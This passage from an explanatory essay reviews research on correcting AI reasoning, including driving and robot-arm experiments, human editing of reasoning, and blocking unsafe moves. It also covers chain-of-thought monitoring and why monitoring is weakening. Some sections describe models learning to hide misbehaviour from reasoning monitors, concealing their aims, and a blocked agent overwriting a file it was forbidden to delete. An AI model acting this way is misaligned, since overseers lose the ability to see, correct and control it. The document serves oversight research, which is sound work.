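More than half of this detector's alarms are false, but it still turns a loss into a gain. In practice, f and d may change once a detector selects the cases. A right answer that the detector wrongly flags may be a close call, and easier to disrupt than a typical right answer.

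Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong for actions. Keeping a file needlessly wastes some disk space, but deleting the only copy does permanent damage. If losing a file is 100 times as bad as keeping one needlessly, even correcting every run is worthwhile in this example, because the benefit of saving 50 files far outweighs the harm of keeping 90 needlessly.

### Better reasoning, with and without better actions

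In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities in two models that take camera images as input, write reasoning and then output movements. Alpamayo 1.5 drives a simulated car, and DeepThinkVLA controls a simulated robot arm. For each model, they tested whether a monitor can detect and improve bad reasoning (*correctability*) and whether the action then changes as intended (*actionability*).

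Their method, TRUST, uses a separate model trained on tens of thousands of reasoning texts that an AI judge had labelled right or wrong. After each token, this model estimates the chance that the finished reasoning will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST reweights the ten most probable next tokens:

new probability of w ∝ π(w) · exp(β · (g(w) − ḡ))

Here π(w) is the original probability of token w, and g(w) is the estimated log odds that the reasoning will end up correct if w comes next. ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens, and β sets the strength of the correction. In the driving experiments β was 15, so if one token's log odds were 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rose by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. TRUST can only choose words to which the model already gave a fairly high probability, so its corrections are close to on-policy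 edits.

The table compares TRUST with a simpler method that writes four complete reasoning texts and keeps the one the separate model rates highest. The robot arm's rates are calculated from Karnik and colleagues' counts of completed tasks.

| Method and outcome | Wrong at first, e (%) | Fixed, f (%) | Disrupted, d (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST, driving reasoning | 24.1 | 76.1 | 5.6 | +14.1 |
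| Best of four, driving reasoning | 24.1 | 46.0 | 1.4 | +10.0 |
| TRUST, robot-arm tasks | 21.1 | 21.3 | 6.5 | −0.6 |

TRUST fixed more of the driving model's wrong reasoning than best of four did, but it also damaged more of the reasoning that was already correct. If these rates held, best of four would be the better choice when fewer than about 12 percent of the reasoning texts were wrong.

TRUST flagged 86.4 percent of the wrong driving texts and 10.3 percent of the right ones. Since 5.6 percent of the right texts ended up wrong, as many as half of the false alarms may have made a right text wrong. The figures also depend on who judges the reasoning. When a second AI judge labelled 100 scenes, the hit rate was 71.2 percent and the gain was 11.7 points.

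The corrections could change how the car drove. In one scene, the model planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own lane had a yellow left-turn arrow. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning about the arrow, the car slowed to a stop.

The safety gain is less certain. Karnik and colleagues report 30.4 percent fewer collisions with TRUST on the 300 hardest clips, from 46 clips with a collision to 32. Over all 888 clips, the number fell only from 144 to 136, which was not statistically significant. The other 588 clips therefore had six more collisions with TRUST than without it. The hardest clips were those where the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the reference route. Clips chosen because the first drive went badly will tend to go better on a second, even if nothing else changes. But best of four left the number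 of collisions on these clips at 46, which suggests that the second drive alone did not produce the drop.

On the hardest clips, TRUST also more than doubled the number of times the reasoning mentioned braking. A car that brakes more often may hit fewer things even if its description of the scene is no more accurate. Adding braking statements at random moments would help separate the effect of extra caution from the effect of correcting the description.

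More accurate reasoning did not help the robot arm complete more tasks. TRUST raised the share of correct claims about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3 to 90.2 percent, but the arm completed 1,181 of 1,509 tasks, compared with 1,190 without TRUST. The outcome changed in 145 tasks, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures. When a grasp or a release was announced in the uncorrected reasoning, the gripper usually hardly moved. It moved in the announced direction 9.0 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9 percent of the time.

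Karnik and colleagues also replaced the arm's reasoning entirely in 100 tasks. The arm completed 86 with its own reasoning, 89 with true reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning, differences small enough to be chance. An overseer who read only the true reasoning would have reported a great improvement. Anyone who plans to correct a model's reasoning could run the same simple test first, since there is no point in supplying true reasoning if gibberish works as well.

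### People who edit the reasoning

In *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025), people act as overseers. The system displays a chain of thought as a graph with one node per step. A user can prune a step and everything that follows from it, or graft on a new step from which the model continues. The model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is now very old.

The study had 24 participants. Accuracy rose from 74.8 percent with ordinary reasoning to 91.7 percent with editing on school arithmetic, and from 68 to 92 percent on planning tasks. Users made about two edits per task. Grafting also removes the faulty steps from the prompt, which may help, since Ni found that leftover wrong reasoning seems to block corrections.

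But many of these participants could probably have solved the arithmetic themselves, and the study has no comparison with people working alone. Someone who knows the answer can keep editing until the model reaches it. In the printed example, a model correctly counts 98 animal legs on a farm and then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes the last two steps and accepts the total of 98, so the model never has to act on a correction.

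Users' trust in the system's answers was 4.6 out of 5 with editing and 2.8 without it. Pather and colleagues welcome this, but acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors or steer the model towards a wrong answer they already believe. Higher trust would make either problem worse.

### Replacing the action

An overseer can also change a model's actions directly, without correcting its reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained small models to write a marker in their reasoning whenever their preferred answer changed, followed by the new answer. One test was a grid game in which an agent had to reach certain objects without breaking a rule such as "avoid water". If the agent settled on a forbidden move, a monitor substituted the last safe move from the agent's reasoning, or had the agent do nothing.

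Blocking unsafe moves and substituting safe ones recovered from earlier in the reasoning raised the success rate from 46 to 96 percent. More than 80 percent of the reasoning texts that ended in an unsafe move had contained a safe one earlier. Because blocking and substitution were combined, the result doesn't show how much the recovered moves added over blocking the unsafe move and doing nothing in its place.

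This approach doesn't need the model to accept a new claim, so it can't fail through bypass or self-repair, but it needs a monitor that recognises unsafe moves. For the grid, the researchers derived rules from the outcomes of moves in recorded training runs. These rules had an F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms) of 99.54 percent, while language models trained for the same job never scored above 66 percent. Few real settings have rules as clear as "avoid water", so the 96 percent is close to a best case.

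Cui and colleagues also tested whether making a model think longer would help. On competition mathematics, they replaced the marker that ends Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a cue to continue. The model then gave another answer in only 31 percent of cases, and it was always the same as the earlier one. Asking a model to reconsider may achieve little unless the overseer also gives it new information.

### Fixing one run or changing later ones

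All of these edits last only until the run ends. If the same agent reads the same kind of log in a later run, it will probably make the same mistake. A correction changes behaviour in later runs only if someone stores it for reuse, changes the instructions or trains the model on it.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, turn corrections into training data. They gave Qwen3-32B instructions about how to reason, such as to reason in Chinese or without commas. An editor, which can be a simple program or another language model, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there, and the editor repeats the process until the text complies. Training then minimises

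−log π(y* | s)

where s is everything up to the failure and y* is the replacement. The model learns only from the replaced tokens and not from the rest of the text, although a separate penalty keeps its other writing close to the original model's.

| Training | Instructions followed (%) | Olympiad mathematics right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 61 |
| Complete edited texts | 40 | 61 |
| Complete responses by GPT-5 | 92 | 43 |
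| Edits only, fixed set | 87 | 57 |
| Edits only, new ones made during training | 97 | 59 |

The second and fourth rows use the same texts, so the large difference between them comes from learning from the edits alone. Copying GPT-5's complete responses worked nearly as well for the instructions but lowered the mathematics score by 18 points. With new kinds of instruction, the version trained on a fixed set of edits complied 68 percent of the time and the version trained on new edits complied 34 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training.

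A false belief is harder to find than a missed comma. *InT* trains on a similar kind of edit to improve final answers, and it needs a reference solution to find the first error. Yakovleva and colleagues also found that detecting errors was difficult when they taught the model to draft a response, check it against a requirement and revise it. Of 631 drafts that broke the requirement, the model flagged and revised 18 percent, and 62 percent of those revisions succeeded. It therefore repaired only about 11 percent of its faulty drafts, mostly because it didn't notice the fault.

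Training on edited reasoning could also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened to models that developers penalised for suspicious reasoning. Yakovleva and colleagues correct the form of the reasoning, where there is little to hide. But an agent trained never to write "The backup is complete" without checking might learn to check, or might just learn to leave the sentence out.

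### The case for corrections

A correction is quick and specific, and it leaves a record of what the overseer changed. If no command has run yet, the overseer can also test the correction immediately. The engineer could have the agent continue 20 times from the old sentence and 20 times from the new one, then compare the commands it proposes. This comparison measures propagation in this case without requiring a theory of how the model reasons.

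Monitoring a model's chain of thought has wide support as one safety measure among several. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with authors from several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls it promising but imperfect and warns that it may be fragile. Corrections share monitoring's main advantage, that the overseer can read what the model wrote before it acts.

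Developers may also be able to strengthen the link between reasoning and answers. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that carries information about their output. This made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. Such models would probably follow corrections more often, but developers would still have to test this, because reasoning can predict an answer without causing it.

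### The case against

Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the longest task the model can complete half the time without writing anything down would probably take a person between 15 and 40 minutes. The same group had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Better general training seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower *perplexity*, meaning the model predicts text better before any specialised training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives more evidence for this link. If the link is causal, making models more capable also makes them less dependent on text that an overseer could correct.

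Models may also gain more control over what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought on request, which it took as a sign that models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from monitors. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report, similarly finds from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

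These studies are about monitoring, not correction. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still use written reasoning when it has some, but an overseer can't correct a claim that the model never writes. The code-tracing results are more directly concerning because the models best at running a function without help were among the least likely to follow an edited trace.

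Corrections are appropriate when a model has made an honest mistake. If a model is concealing its aims, everything it writes may be true, and correcting its statements does not address the concealment.

### When another response is safer

**Changing the input** is better when the source of the mistake is still in the prompt. In the backup example, correcting the log as well as the sentence prevented most of the remaining deletions. An engineer who can repair the log should do that and restart the agent, to remove both the false log and the reasoning based on it.

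Using a tool makes sense when a fixed rule determines the result from the claim, as in adding up rubric scores, because the model then can't fall back on its earlier answer.

**Blocking the action** is safer when a mistake would be irreversible, when the overseer can tell that an action is unacceptable but doesn't know what is true, or when the model may be hiding something. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI describes stopping an agent before it causes harm as a core use of monitors. Detection can also trigger human review, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes, and that review gives someone time to find out what is true. A false alarm then usually causes only a delay, although even a delay can do harm in a moving car or an operating theatre.

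But blocking doesn't change what the agent believes. An agent that still thinks the backup is complete may free up the space another way, perhaps by overwriting the file it wasn't allowed to delete. The engineer could hold every command that alters the original until a separate program has compared the two copies, then put the result in the log and let the agent plan again. The file is still there even if the agent ignores the result.
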